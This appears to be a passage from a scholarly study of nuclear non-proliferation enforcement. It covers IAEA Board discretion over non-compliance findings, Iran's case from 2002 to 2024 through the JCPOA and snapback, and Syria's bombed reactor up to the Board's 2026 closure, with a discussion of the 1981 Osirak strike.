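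His best evidence is that Iran used the inconsistencies in its defence. It argued that the Board had no legal basis for reporting it because the inspectors had never used the word "non-compliance". The inspectors had not used the word about Libya either, but Iran's argument was harder to answer because the Board had let similar failures by South Korea and Egypt pass.

Findlay replies that a rule with an "unless it said otherwise" clause would leave the Director General with as much choice as before. Officials might also put awkward cases in the annual safeguards report instead, where they attract less notice. Goldschmidt considers this unlikely, because a cover-up would ruin the IAEA's credibility if discovered. He may be too confident. Findlay points out that a Director General has an institutional reason to hold on to a case, because reporting it to the Council brings more work and less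 control.

Governors might also become more reluctant to make findings if each one had automatic consequences. As a hypothetical example, suppose the Board makes a finding in 80 per cent of serious cases and the Council currently imposes consequences after 30 per cent of findings, so that a violator faces consequences 24 per cent of the time. If consequences became automatic, the Board's rate could fall to 30 per cent and a violator would still face them slightly more often than before. The standing resolution could therefore make consequences more likely even if the Board became much more reluctant. The greater difficulties are that all five permanent members would have to let the resolution pass, and that a determined violator could ignore an order to suspend enrichment.

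Findlay (2016) observes in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* that none of the cases followed the path laid down in the Statute, and he thinks the Board has generally benefited from being able to improvise. The Board can decline to make a finding, make one and delay the report, report for information only, or report at once and expect the Council to act. The amount of material is a poor guide to the right response. North Korea's discrepancy looked small but pointed to a weapons programme, while South Korea's did not point to one. The quarrel over Egypt's letter also shows that a threat to go to the Board can settle a matter faster than a formal process would.

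Flexibility can also help violators. Heinonen complained that ElBaradei's habit of postponing reports until a situation was clearer gave guilty states time to fix the problem before inspectors returned. Findlay himself lists the political questions that governors will always ask, starting with whether the accused state is an ally. He still thinks the Board should tell the Council about every safeguards breach that amounts to non-compliance, including Egypt's, even if only for information. His position is close to Goldschmidt's, and they disagree mainly about whether reporting should be automatic.

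Carlson would let the Board keep using its judgement but have governments agree on a definition of non-compliance, such as his own "material breach". He thinks findings will lose credibility if nobody can say what the term means. In earlier work he suggested questions the Board could ask, such as whether the undeclared activity could produce material for a bomb, whether the breaches form a pattern, and whether the state is obstructing inspectors. Governors from rival blocs could then debate the same questions, even if they disagreed on the answers.

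Peter Jenkins, a former British governor, sees two dangers in a precise definition. A majority might refuse to report a serious case because it fell just outside the wording, and governments would lose the freedom to delay a finding while diplomacy continued. He would rather let past decisions accumulate as something like case law. This approach is attractive, but it would make the South Korea and Egypt decisions precedents, which worries Goldschmidt. Findlay adds that an accused state could dispute almost every term in Carlson's questions, including "pattern" and "obstruct". Carlson accepts that no definition could be applied mechanically, so he is in effect asking for a shared starting point.

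Many governments in the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, object that powerful states use the Board for political ends. The events of autumn 2004 strongly support their objection. The United States had been arguing that the Board must automatically report Iran, yet in November its ambassador said that South Korea's violation was not worth reporting. The reports also go to the Security Council, where the five recognised nuclear powers can protect friendly governments.

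But Egypt belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, and it was treated as leniently as South Korea. Jenkins expects non-aligned governments to resist firmer rules too, even though complaints about selective treatment seem to support them, because rules that made reports more likely would strengthen the controls on these governments without matching progress on disarmament or access to nuclear technology. Support for findings on the Board has meanwhile declined, and more governors abstain. Findlay attributes this largely to the split between Western and non-aligned members, but also to more complex cases and more ambiguous evidence.

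### The unused tribunal

Neither the IAEA nor any state has used the arbitration that safeguards agreements provide for. A tribunal could not rule on possible diversion, but it could decide narrower questions. Fisher and Mayhew, in *Safeguards Non-Compliance and the Utility of Arbitration under Safeguards Agreements*, suggest long-running obstruction of inspectors as one example. Another might be uncertainty like Egypt's about small research quantities, if a state raised the question before anyone suspected it of hiding something. A tribunal's decision would be binding, and harder to dismiss as political than a vote of 35 governments. But if the IAEA brought a case and lost, its reputation would suffer, and other states might bring weak cases of their own. Fisher and Mayhew recommend keeping arbitration as a last resort after diplomacy.

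### Managing compliance or enforcing it

The quarrel over the Board's discretion is part of a wider debate about treaties. In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments usually intend to keep the agreements they sign, and that when they fail, the usual causes are unclear wording, a lack of administrative capacity, or the time it takes to change established practices. Because sanctions do little about these causes and are expensive and hard to organise, the Chayeses recommended openness, technical help, dispute settlement and steady pressure to explain and correct lapses. South Korea and Egypt fit this account well. Both corrected their declarations without any penalty, and South Korea also dismissed staff and set up a new oversight body.

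George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied the following year in "Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" They accepted that most states comply with most treaties, but thought this was mainly because most treaties require little. They measured the depth of an agreement by how far it makes governments depart from what they would have done without it. A deep agreement gives each party more to gain from cheating, so deterring it takes a larger penalty. In the deterrence calculation based on Iklé's argument, the required penalty rises in proportion to the gain G. High compliance with shallow treaties is therefore weak evidence that a deep one could survive without enforcement.

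The NPT requires little change from the many members that do not want a bomb, and helping them comply is probably enough. North Korea had to give up much more under the treaty, and help with record-keeping would not have made much difference. But the IAEA Board has to choose a response before it knows which kind of state it is dealing with, because a few grams of undeclared plutonium may look the same in both cases early on.

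Libya's case supports both schools. Libya cheated deliberately and changed course under sanctions and perhaps the fear of war. But it also needed inspectors to confirm what it had given up and governments willing to reward it. Roberts wrote in 2001 that there were few examples of restored compliance without regime change. Romania fits that pattern, but Libya became an exception in 2003.

Enforcement also depends on governments being willing to carry it out. Harald Müller, in "Compliance Politics" (2000), agrees with Roberts that states rarely join in enforcement unless the violation threatens them. Roberts adds that multilateral arms control has come to depend on a few especially interested governments, above all the United States, whose interest varies. The United States and Britain pressed Libya for years partly because the Lockerbie bombing had killed their citizens. The United States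 was also the government best placed to press for a finding of noncompliance against South Korea, but it was South Korea's main ally.

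## Iran: delay, sanctions and a negotiated agreement, 2002 to 2024

The dispute over how much discretion the Board had in judging a breach was mostly about Iran. IAEA inspectors first saw Iran's secret enrichment plant in February 2003. The Board found Iran non-compliant in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006, three years after the visit. The Board had reported North Korea about nine months after the first inconsistencies emerged.

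### What came to light

On 14 August 2002 an Iranian exile group told reporters in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. Several governments had passed suspicions about Iran to the IAEA since the early 1990s. Findlay thinks the agency could act this time because the claims were specific and public. Iran promised the agency a visit in October, then postponed it until February 2003.

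ElBaradei and his inspectors found an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy water production plant at Arak. Iran planned to use the heavy water in a reactor whose spent fuel would have contained plutonium well suited to weapons. Iran had also imported uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin, without declaring it.

Iran said it had not been obliged to declare Natanz. Its arrangement with the IAEA required it to describe a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. Other countries had accepted a newer rule, modified Code 3.1, which requires notice as soon as a government decides to build, but Iran accepted it only in 2003. Iran therefore had an arguable case about the building, but not about the undeclared uranium gas, some of which it had used to test centrifuges at a workshop in Tehran. Inspectors later learned of plutonium experiments too.

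### Two years without the word

In June 2003 the United States pressed ElBaradei to use the term "non-compliance" in his report, hoping to trigger the automatic referral that American officials read into the IAEA's Statute. ElBaradei instead wrote of "failures" in June and "breaches" in November. The IAEA's lawyers had told him that "breach" and "non-compliance" meant the same thing and that he could use either. The question had not come up over Iraq, North Korea or Romania because the governors had broadly agreed about those cases.

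ElBaradei said he avoided the word so as not to prejudge the Board's decision. He was also cautious because the United States had just invaded Iraq despite his reports, and because he feared that Iran, if pressed too hard, would follow North Korea out of the NPT. His November report also stated that there was "no evidence" so far of a link to a weapons programme. Findlay considers this statement technically true but unnecessary and tone deaf, and the American governor accused the agency of dismissing its own findings.

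Findlay defends ElBaradei's choice of words because it left the judgement to governments. But the Board copied his language into its own resolution that month, so his wording would have had political effects whichever term he used. His wording probably did less to delay a finding than the diplomacy of France, Germany and Britain, which wanted time to negotiate.

The three European governments offered to keep the case away from the Security Council if Iran suspended enrichment. In the Tehran Declaration of 21 October 2003, Iran agreed to do so and to sign the Additional Protocol. The two sides had not settled what suspension covered, and Iran continued some enrichment-related work. After a critical Board resolution in June 2004, Iran resumed making and testing centrifuges. The Paris Agreement that November defined the suspension more carefully. Iran signed it the day before ElBaradei's next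 report went to governors, and the Board again put off a finding.

The delay had benefits. Iran enriched almost no uranium for about two years and applied the Additional Protocol, which gave inspectors much of their evidence. But Hassan Rouhani, Iran's chief negotiator, later told an Iranian audience that technicians had been installing equipment at the Isfahan uranium conversion plant while he talked to the Europeans.

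In August 2005, under a new president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, Iran restarted uranium conversion. The Europeans drafted a resolution that would have sent the case to the Security Council, then removed the referral when China and Russia objected. On 24 September the Board found Iran non-compliant by 22 votes to one, with 12 abstentions. In November the Board again put off a referral while Russia offered to enrich uranium for Iran on Russian soil. By then Iran had handed over a document on casting uranium metal into hemispheres, a shape used in bombs.

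Iran rejected the Russian offer and in January 2006 began removing IAEA seals at Natanz. On 4 February the Board reported Iran to the Council by 27 votes to three, with five abstentions. Two days later Iran said it would stop applying the Additional Protocol, so inspectors lost much of their access just as the case reached the Council, which could impose sanctions.

### Six resolutions and 19,000 centrifuges

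The Council adopted six resolutions on Iran between 2006 and 2010. The Board had already asked Iran to suspend enrichment, and the resolutions made this a legal obligation. Four of them also imposed sanctions. The table lists the resolutions with the approximate number of centrifuges installed at Natanz.

| Resolution | Main demands and bans | Centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| 1696, July 2006 | Suspend enrichment and reprocessing within a month, no sanctions yet | 164 |
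| 1737, December 2006 | Also suspend heavy-water work. Ban on supplying sensitive nuclear and missile goods, asset freezes | 330 |
| 1747, March 2007 | Ban on Iranian arms exports, more asset freezes | 1,300 (April) |
| 1803, March 2008 | Travel bans on some officials, ban on more dual-use goods | 3,000 |
| 1835, September 2008 | Repeated earlier demands | 3,800 |
| 1929, June 2010 | Ban on selling Iran heavy weapons, ban on work on nuclear-capable missiles, tighter financial limits | 8,500 |

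By late 2013 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges at two sites. The sanctions may have slowed this growth by making parts harder to buy, and sabotage did some damage. A computer worm called Stuxnet, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, apparently wrecked about a thousand centrifuges around the end of 2009, but Iran replaced them within months.

Iran also cut back what it told inspectors. In March 2007 it said it would no longer follow modified Code 3.1, although its safeguards agreement did not allow it to drop the rule unilaterally. It later used this decision to justify keeping secret an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, which it disclosed to the IAEA in September 2009. The Board called the secrecy "inconsistent with" Iran's obligations but made no new finding of non-compliance. In February 2010 Iran began enriching to 20 per cent, the threshold for highly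 enriched uranium.

None of the UN resolutions banned Iran's oil exports, and China would not have accepted a ban. The United States and the European Union instead imposed their own restrictions. A US law of December 2011 exposed foreign banks to penalties if they handled oil payments through Iran's central bank, unless their country was significantly cutting its purchases of Iranian oil. In March 2012 SWIFT, the network banks use for international payment messages, disconnected many Iranian banks, and in July an EU ban on Iranian oil took full effect. Iran's crude exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to just over 1 million in 2013.

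### What the 2015 agreement limited

Iran and six governments (the United States, Russia, China, France, Germany and Britain) reached an interim deal, the Joint Plan of Action, in November 2013. The deal, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *Text of the Joint Plan of Action*, foresaw "a mutually defined enrichment programme", whereas the Security Council had been ordering Iran to stop enriching since 2006. The final agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), followed on 14 July 2015.

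| | Late 2013 | Under the JCPOA | Duration of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | About 10,000 | 5,060 | 10 years |
| Highest enrichment | 20 per cent | 3.67 per cent | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | Several tonnes | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Enrichment at Fordow | Yes | None | 15 years |

The American negotiators designed these limits around breakout time, the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Building the bomb itself would take longer. The negotiators estimated that the agreement lengthened breakout time from two or three months to at least a year.

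A rough calculation shows how the limits produced that figure. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU). To turn F kilograms of uranium at concentration f into P kilograms at p, leaving W kilograms of waste at w, a plant must do

P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)]

The next table applies this to one significant quantity (25 kg of uranium-235) in uranium enriched to 90 per cent. It assumes that each first-generation centrifuge does 0.9 SWU a year. The waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in the top row. In each later row, the waste has the same concentration as the starting material in the row above.

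| Starting concentration | Work needed | Time with 5,060 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 per cent (natural) | 5,400 SWU | 14 months |
| 3.67 per cent | 1,500 SWU | 4 months |
| 20 per cent | 290 SWU | 3 weeks |
| 60 per cent | 60 SWU | 5 days |

Most of the work of enrichment goes into the early stages, so the limit on the stockpile mattered as much as the limit on machines. The 300 kg limit was measured as uranium hexafluoride, and that amount would have supplied only about a quarter of the material needed for the four-month route. Iran would have had to start mostly from natural uranium, for a total of about a year. The same formula gives about two months for 2013, when Iran had 10,000 machines running and plenty of low-enriched uranium. These estimates ignore the time needed to reconnect the machines for higher enrichment, but they also assume that Iran would not reinstall its stored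 centrifuges.

Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol and to let inspectors monitor its centrifuge workshops for 20 years and its uranium mines and mills for 25. Unlike an ordinary safeguards agreement, the deal set deadlines for resolving disputes over access. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, it and the IAEA had 14 days to settle the matter. The Joint Commission, made up of all the participants and the EU, then had seven days to decide what Iran should do, and Iran had three days to do it. Five of the commission's eight members could make a decision, so Iran, Russia and China could not block one together.

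The negotiators were less strict about the past. The IAEA had spent years asking about "possible military dimensions", including explosives tests and work on fitting a warhead to a missile. In December 2015 it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003 and that some work had continued afterwards, but it found no credible sign of weapons work after 2009. Findlay notes that the IAEA called some of Iran's explanations implausible and acknowledged that its inspectors had been unable to verify what happened at the Parchin military base. The Board closed the inquiry anyway on 15 December.

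Without that decision, there might have been no agreement. Iran's leaders had always denied seeking a bomb, so a full confession would have humiliated them, and Saddam's experience gave them little reason to think confessing would help. But the Board gave up much of its leverage over the unanswered questions, and some of them arose again four years later.

### From complaint to restored sanctions

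Iran wanted the UN sanctions to end. Western governments would end them only if they could restore them without Russia's or China's agreement. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) met both demands. It cancelled the six earlier resolutions once the IAEA confirmed, on 16 January 2016, that Iran had carried out its first commitments. It also set out how those resolutions could return. The table shows the standard timetable, starting with the JCPOA's own dispute procedure.

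| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A participant complains to the Joint Commission |
| 15 | If the dispute continues, a participant can take it to the foreign ministers, to a three-member Advisory Board, or to both |
| 30 | The Commission has up to five days to consider the Advisory Board's non-binding opinion |
| 35 | The complaining government can notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance" |
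| 45 | If no Council member has proposed a resolution to continue the sanctions relief, the Council's president must propose one |
| 65 | Last day for the vote. If the resolution has not passed, the old sanctions return at midnight, Greenwich Mean Time |

According to *Joint Commission*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the Commission had to meet within a week of a request, or within three days if the matter was urgent or concerned access. The Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Dispute Resolution Mechanism That Could Lead to the Snap Back* (2020) notes that the Commission and the ministers could each extend their 15 days by consensus, as often as they wished. The accused government could not extend the deadline alone. Once the complaint reached the Council, the complaining government could stop the process by reporting that the issue was resolved.

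The Security Council normally needs nine votes and no veto to impose sanctions, so one friendly permanent member can protect a violator. Under Resolution 2231, a complaint against Iran would bring sanctions back unless the Council met that same threshold to continue relief. If Britain complained, it could restore the sanctions by vetoing the resolution to continue relief, even if the other 14 members supported Iran. Russia couldn't use its own veto to protect Iran, because it would need that resolution to pass.

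Baruch had tried and failed to abolish the veto for atomic violations in 1946. Snapback kept the veto but let a permanent member use it to restore sanctions rather than block them. This was possible because Russia and China agreed to it before there was a violation to argue about, as part of a bargain they wanted. Snapback raised r, the probability of a response in the deterrence calculation, by removing the need for a new agreement after a violation. The 65-day procedure also fit easily within a breakout time of a year, though it would have been too slow for the two or three months of 2013.

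The design had weaknesses too. Iran had warned that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its commitments, and the resolution recorded the warning. Using snapback would therefore probably destroy the agreement it enforced, which made it a poor response to small breaches. Snapback also restored only the UN sanctions, while the more damaging oil and banking sanctions depended on the United States and the European Union. The arrangement was due to expire ten years after Adoption Day, which the Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Deal Takes Effect* dates to 18 October 2015. Three European governments used snapback in 2025, weeks before that deadline.

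The resolution also says that the JCPOA sets no precedent for any other country, so governments that want a similar clause elsewhere will have to negotiate a new one.

### The American withdrawal and Iran's reply

Snapback guarded against a violation by Iran. On 8 May 2018, however, President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the agreement and would restore its own sanctions. Iran was complying at the time, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Iran's Nuclear Program*, and continued to comply for another year. Iran complained to the Joint Commission, which had no power over the United States. Taking the complaint to the Security Council would have made no sense, because the only automatic result was the return of UN sanctions on Iran.

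Iran's remaining remedy was to reduce its compliance, and it cited two paragraphs of the JCPOA that allowed this if sanctions returned or a dispute went unresolved. The European governments rejected this reading. Iran exceeded the 300 kg stockpile limit in July 2019 and the 3.67 per cent enrichment limit a few days later. It restarted enrichment at Fordow in November. Enrichment reached 20 per cent in January 2021 and 60 per cent that April, just after an explosion at Natanz that Iran blamed on Israel.

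Each step Iran took put pressure on the Europeans to deliver economic relief, but none was large enough to make them want to end the agreement. On 14 January 2020 they began the dispute procedure. Three weeks later the participants extended the deadline indefinitely, according to Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes. The Europeans still hoped to save the agreement, and the procedure let them register a complaint without making the return of sanctions more likely.

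In August 2020 the United States notified the UN Security Council of Iran's violations and claimed to have triggered snapback. Only a "JCPOA participant State" could do that, and American officials had been saying for two years that the United States was no longer a participant. Most Council members considered the notification invalid, and the Secretary-General took no action. The next administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

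### Lost cameras and old sites

That same month Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the JCPOA's extra monitoring. The IAEA negotiated a stopgap under which its cameras kept recording while Iran held the data. If the agreement was revived, Iran would hand over the data so inspectors could reconstruct what they had missed. In June 2021 an attack damaged a centrifuge workshop at Karaj and some of the cameras there. Iran removed the cameras and kept inspectors out of the workshop for months.

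In June 2022 the IAEA Board criticised Iran over undeclared sites, and Iran responded by telling the agency to remove all the equipment it had installed under the JCPOA. The Board could have avoided provoking Iran only by ignoring the country's refusal to answer inspectors' questions. The agency later said it had lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's centrifuge production and could not restore it. Even a new agreement would therefore start without a reliable count of centrifuges. Any later estimate of breakout time would be less certain, because Iran could have put uncounted centrifuges in a hidden plant.

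The dispute over the sites grew out of Iran's past weapons work, an issue the Board had closed in 2015. In 2018 Israeli agents took part of Iran's archive on that work out of Tehran. From 2019 the IAEA reported particles of processed uranium at undeclared locations. The Congressional Research Service counts three such locations. Iran let inspectors in after long delays but did not explain the particles convincingly. It suggested sabotage and dismissed the information behind the agency's questions as Israeli forgery. By May 2023 inspectors had accepted a possible explanation for one site.

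The Board passed one resolution on Iran in 2020, two in 2022 and two in 2024. None found Iran non-compliant. In November 2022 it called Iran's cooperation "essential and urgent", the wording it had used against North Korea. The last resolution, in November 2024, asked for a comprehensive report by the following spring, and Iran responded by starting to feed gas into several thousand additional advanced centrifuges.

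By then Iran held about 182 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, containing some 109 kg of uranium-235, more than four significant quantities. In July 2024 Antony Blinken, the US Secretary of State, put the breakout time at one or two weeks. Snapback still took 30 days after a government notified the Council.

### Did sanctions or concessions produce the agreement?

Iran's economy was shrinking when Rouhani campaigned for sanctions relief and won the presidency in June 2013. He had an interim deal within six months. Supporters of economic pressure think the sanctions obviously led to the deal. They point out that Iran ignored the Council's demands for years while it could still sell its oil, and accepted deep cuts to its programme after its exports halved.

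Trita Parsi argues in *Losing an Enemy* (2017) that the decisive change was in the American position. In secret talks in Oman in early 2013, months before Rouhani's election, American officials indicated that they could accept limited enrichment in Iran. Iran had refused for a decade to permanently give up enrichment. In March 2005, when it had almost no working centrifuges, it proposed to start with 3,000 at Natanz and expand later. The Europeans rejected this, and under the agreement reached ten years later Iran kept 5,060 running. On this view, the sanctions mostly gave Iran time to build more centrifuges to bargain with.

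The comparison with 2005 is a little unfair, because that offer would eventually have allowed tens of thousands of centrifuges. Iran did propose to turn all its enriched uranium into fuel rods immediately, to rule out enriching it further, but the offer had no fixed cap like the later 300 kg. The oil sanctions and the American concession also came within about a year of each other, so we cannot use their timing to separate their effects. Richard Nephew, who worked on sanctions for the American negotiating team, argues more usefully in *The Art of Sanctions* (2017) that sanctions need to hurt but also need a stated goal the target can bear to meet. The demand for zero enrichment did not give Iran such a goal.

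Events after 2018 support him. The United States cut Iran's oil exports below their 2013 level and demanded an end to all enrichment, but Iran enriched more. Defenders of the policy reply that the Biden administration enforced the oil sanctions too loosely after 2021 for the pressure to work. But that administration also offered to return to the 2015 terms, and its talks with Iran failed too. Among other things, Iran wanted a guarantee, which no American president could give, that the next president would not withdraw again.

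## Syria, and what studies find about military strikes and sanctions, 1981 to 2026

For most of the dispute with Iran, governments argued about what inspectors had found and how long to wait. In Syria, Israel bombed a suspected reactor in September 2007, and nobody told the IAEA about the building until April 2008. The Board of Governors closed the case only in September 2026, after a new Syrian government showed inspectors the reactor's fuel. Syria is also one of the few cases scholars can use to study whether bombing and sanctions keep governments from getting nuclear weapons.

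### A reactor bombed before inspectors knew of it

In spring 2007 Israeli officials showed the United States photographs from inside a building near the Euphrates, in Syria's Deir ez-Zor province. The building seemed to hold a nearly finished reactor like North Korea's at Yongbyon. In his memoir *Decision Points* (2010), President Bush writes that American intelligence had high confidence that it was a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because analysts could not locate the plants needed to turn the reactor's plutonium into a bomb. Bush preferred to expose the reactor and demand that Syria dismantle it, with military force in reserve, but Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, did not want to wait.

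Israel had a practical reason to bomb the reactor before it started up. A reactor that has never run contains little radioactive material, but bombing one after startup can contaminate the surrounding area. An IAEA investigation or a Security Council debate might have lasted past startup.

Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on 6 September 2007. Days later Syria demolished what was left, bulldozed the site and put a new building over the rubble, according to the Washington Institute (2008). The IAEA could not get sharp commercial satellite images of the site from before 24 October, when the levelling was well under way. For the first weeks after the strike, it had to rely on images that governments gave it the next year.

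Syria let inspectors visit the site once, on 23 June 2008. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008), ElBaradei reported that the inspectors' samples contained a significant number of chemically processed uranium particles. Syria said the uranium must have come from the Israeli missiles. This was unlikely, because weapons makers use depleted uranium and these particles had the isotopic mix of natural uranium. The IAEA thought the particles' shape and distribution also made missiles an unlikely source.

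The pumps and pipes were stronger evidence. Syria said that pumps on the river supplied a civilian water treatment plant about 5 km away. According to the IAEA's 2011 report of the same title, the pumps were not connected to that plant before the bombing. Pipes ran to the destroyed building and another ran from it back to the river, as a reactor's cooling system would need. After the bombing, Syria removed parts of the return pipe and connected the pumps to the treatment plant.

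Syria's atomic energy agency had also bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that makes concrete better at blocking radiation. It said the barite was for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping papers listed its use as acid filtration. The agency stopped the deliveries after the bombing.

The IAEA estimated that the reactor would have produced at least 25 MW of heat, about the same as the one at Yongbyon. As a rule of thumb, reactors of this type make about 0.9 g of plutonium for each megawatt of heat sustained for a day. If Syria had run the reactor 80 per cent of the time, it would have made

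25 × 365 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 6,600 g

of plutonium a year, or a little less than one significant quantity.

### The special inspection that nobody requested

Governments had also told the IAEA about three other sites in Syria that seemed connected to the reactor. On 2 May 2008, the agency asked to see them. Satellite images taken shortly afterwards showed landscaping and the removal of large containers. Syria then refused access, saying the sites were military and unrelated to nuclear work. The IAEA replied, as it had to North Korea in 1993, that safeguards agreements do not exempt military sites.

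The obvious next step was a special inspection. James Acton, Mark Fitzpatrick and Pierre Goldschmidt publicly urged the IAEA to request one in February 2009, partly because they feared that the power would weaken if it went unused. Neither ElBaradei nor Yukiya Amano, who succeeded him that December, requested one. Several things probably weighed against a request. North Korea had responded to the last contested one by giving notice that it would leave the NPT, and Syria had already cleared the main site. Many governors were also angry with Israel for bombing first and with the United States for staying silent.

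The decision not to request a special inspection looks worse in hindsight. If Syria had refused one, the Board could have acted on the refusal, as it had with North Korea, without first establishing what the destroyed building was. Instead, the IAEA spent three years working out what the building had been from photographs, pipes and dust samples.

Syria did cooperate on a smaller matter. Inspectors found unexplained uranium particles at its research reactor in Damascus. Syria gave two explanations that the samples contradicted, then admitted that scientists had prepared tens of grams of an undeclared uranium compound there. The IAEA accepted this account in 2011 and went back to handling the matter through routine inspections. Partial cooperation like this made it easier for Syria's supporters on the Board to argue for more time.

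In May 2011 Amano concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. On 9 June the Board found Syria in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. Seventeen governors voted in favour, 11 abstained, and six, including Russia and China, voted against. Amano defended the timing by saying the IAEA had given Syria ample opportunity to cooperate, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor*.

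The Board based its finding on the undeclared construction and the missing design information, so it did not have to decide whether Syria had diverted nuclear material. That made the finding easier to reach, because inspectors had found only particles of it.

The Council discussed the case in July but took no action. China's ambassador questioned why the Council should take up something that no longer existed. By then the Syrian government was shooting protesters, and Russia and China, which objected to NATO's intervention in Libya, were resisting any measure against Syria. In February 2012 Syria told the IAEA that it would answer the agency's questions later, citing the security situation, and it gave no substantive answer for twelve years.

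### What Syria disclosed in 2026

Syria began to give inspectors more access before its government fell. Grossi met President Bashar al-Assad in March 2024, and in June Syria let inspectors take samples at two of the three related locations, according to the IAEA's 2024 report on Syria. Rebels overthrew Assad that December. In June 2025 the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, agreed to give the IAEA unrestricted access, and by September the agency had confirmed that the 2024 samples contained processed uranium.

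The most important evidence was at another site, which Syria had never declared. Syria wrote to the IAEA about it on 17 July 2026, according to Davenport (2026), in *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*. Inspectors went there in August and found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Some 55 tonnes of it were in fuel rods made in Syria, according to Murphy (2026), in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*. The rods held slightly more fuel than North Korea unloaded from its Yongbyon reactor in 1994, so they were probably a full load for Syria's reactor.

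The 73 tonnes of uranium metal contain about 520 kg of uranium-235, or nearly seven significant quantities. Nobody could make a bomb from the metal without a reactor or an enrichment plant, but it had been in Syria for years without being inspected. Albright and colleagues had warned in 2013 that Syria might have about 50 tonnes of uranium metal, and inspectors had no way to look for it.

Digging at the bombed site also exposed cooling equipment that matched a reactor's. The IAEA reported that one of the related locations had been for converting uranium or making fuel and another for "planned reprocessing activities", according to the Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). The apparent lack of a reprocessing plant had been one reason for the American analysts' doubts in 2007. Grossi told reporters that the reactor's design was very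 efficient at making material for weapons, according to Liechtenstein's *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026). The evidence does not prove that Assad had ordered a bomb, but it makes an innocent purpose hard to believe.

On 9 September the Board resolved by consensus that Syria was no longer in non-compliance (Murphy 2026, *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*). Iraq's case never ended so clearly. A week earlier, the IAEA was still waiting for results from samples taken at two other locations, where inspectors had seen no nuclear material or equipment (Zappei 2026, *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*). Syria intends to keep the uranium under IAEA seals and cameras, though Israel has objected.

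Israel may already have known about the new site. According to Ynet's *73 tons of uranium revealed at secret nuclear site in Syria*, Israeli officials say their air force bombed the entrances to a nuclear store in Syria soon after Assad fell, to keep people out. The IAEA has not said whether that store is the site Syria declared. If it is, Israel again found and bombed a nuclear site before inspectors saw it.

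### Osirak, 1981

Israel had bombed a reactor once before, on 7 June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a 40 MW research reactor that France was building for Iraq at Tuwaitha. Iraq had declared Osirak, and the IAEA was due to inspect it. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack in Resolution 487 and called it a serious threat to the whole safeguards regime. It passed no such resolution after the 2007 strike on Syria. In *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026), Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna was still asking for Israel to be held accountable.

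Supporters of the Osirak strike say it removed Iraq's quickest route to a bomb. Operators could have put natural uranium in or around the reactor's core, where some of it would have turned into plutonium. After the strike, Iraq switched to enriching uranium, and it still had no bomb when it went to war with the United States ten years later. There is also good evidence that Saddam wanted a bomb before the strike. In "Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb" (2011), Hal Brands and David Palkki quote captured records from the late 1970s in which he hoped that an Arab bomb would stop Israel from using its own, so that Arab armies could fight a long conventional war.

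Braut-Hegghammer disputes that the strike succeeded in "Revisiting Osirak" (2011), which draws on Iraqi documents and the accounts of Iraqi scientists. She argues that the reactor's design made it poorly suited to producing plutonium for weapons, and that IAEA inspectors and French technicians would probably have noticed an attempt. Before the strike, Iraq was interested in nuclear weapons but had no firm plan and little funding for them. Afterwards Saddam released Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist, from detention and had him begin a secret enrichment programme.

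Khidhir Hamza, another scientist in the programme, said in 2003 that it grew from 400 people and $400 million to 7,000 people and $10 billion after the bombing. He was a defector with a reputation for exaggeration, so his figures may be unreliable. But he and Jafar both described a much larger effort after the bombing, even though they disagreed about much else, including how serious Iraq's weapons plans were before 1981.

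On this evidence, the strike probably led Iraq to replace a visible programme that was some way from a bomb with a hidden one that it pursued with more determination. Whether the strike did more good than harm depends on what Iraq would have done with Osirak, which nobody can know. The hidden programme took years to separate any isotopes, so Israel did gain time, but only the war over Kuwait ended the programme.

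The fuel survived the bombing in both Iraq and Syria. France had already delivered about 12 kg of highly enriched uranium for Iraq's reactors, which was part of the material Iraq later planned to use in its crash programme. Syria's 55 tonnes of fuel rods still existed 19 years after its reactor was destroyed.

After the strikes on their reactors, Iraq still had oil money and a large corps of scientists who could try other methods, whereas Syria had relied on North Korea for its reactor design. Syrian officials told inspectors in 2008 that the building could not have been a reactor because the country lacked the people for a nuclear plant. Their claim about the building was false, but the shortage may help explain why no second reactor has come to light. The civil war that began in 2011 would have stopped most projects anyway. The Islamic State captured the area around the site in 2014, and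 Israeli officials have since pointed out that it might have captured a reactor if Israel had not bombed the site.

### What studies of strikes find

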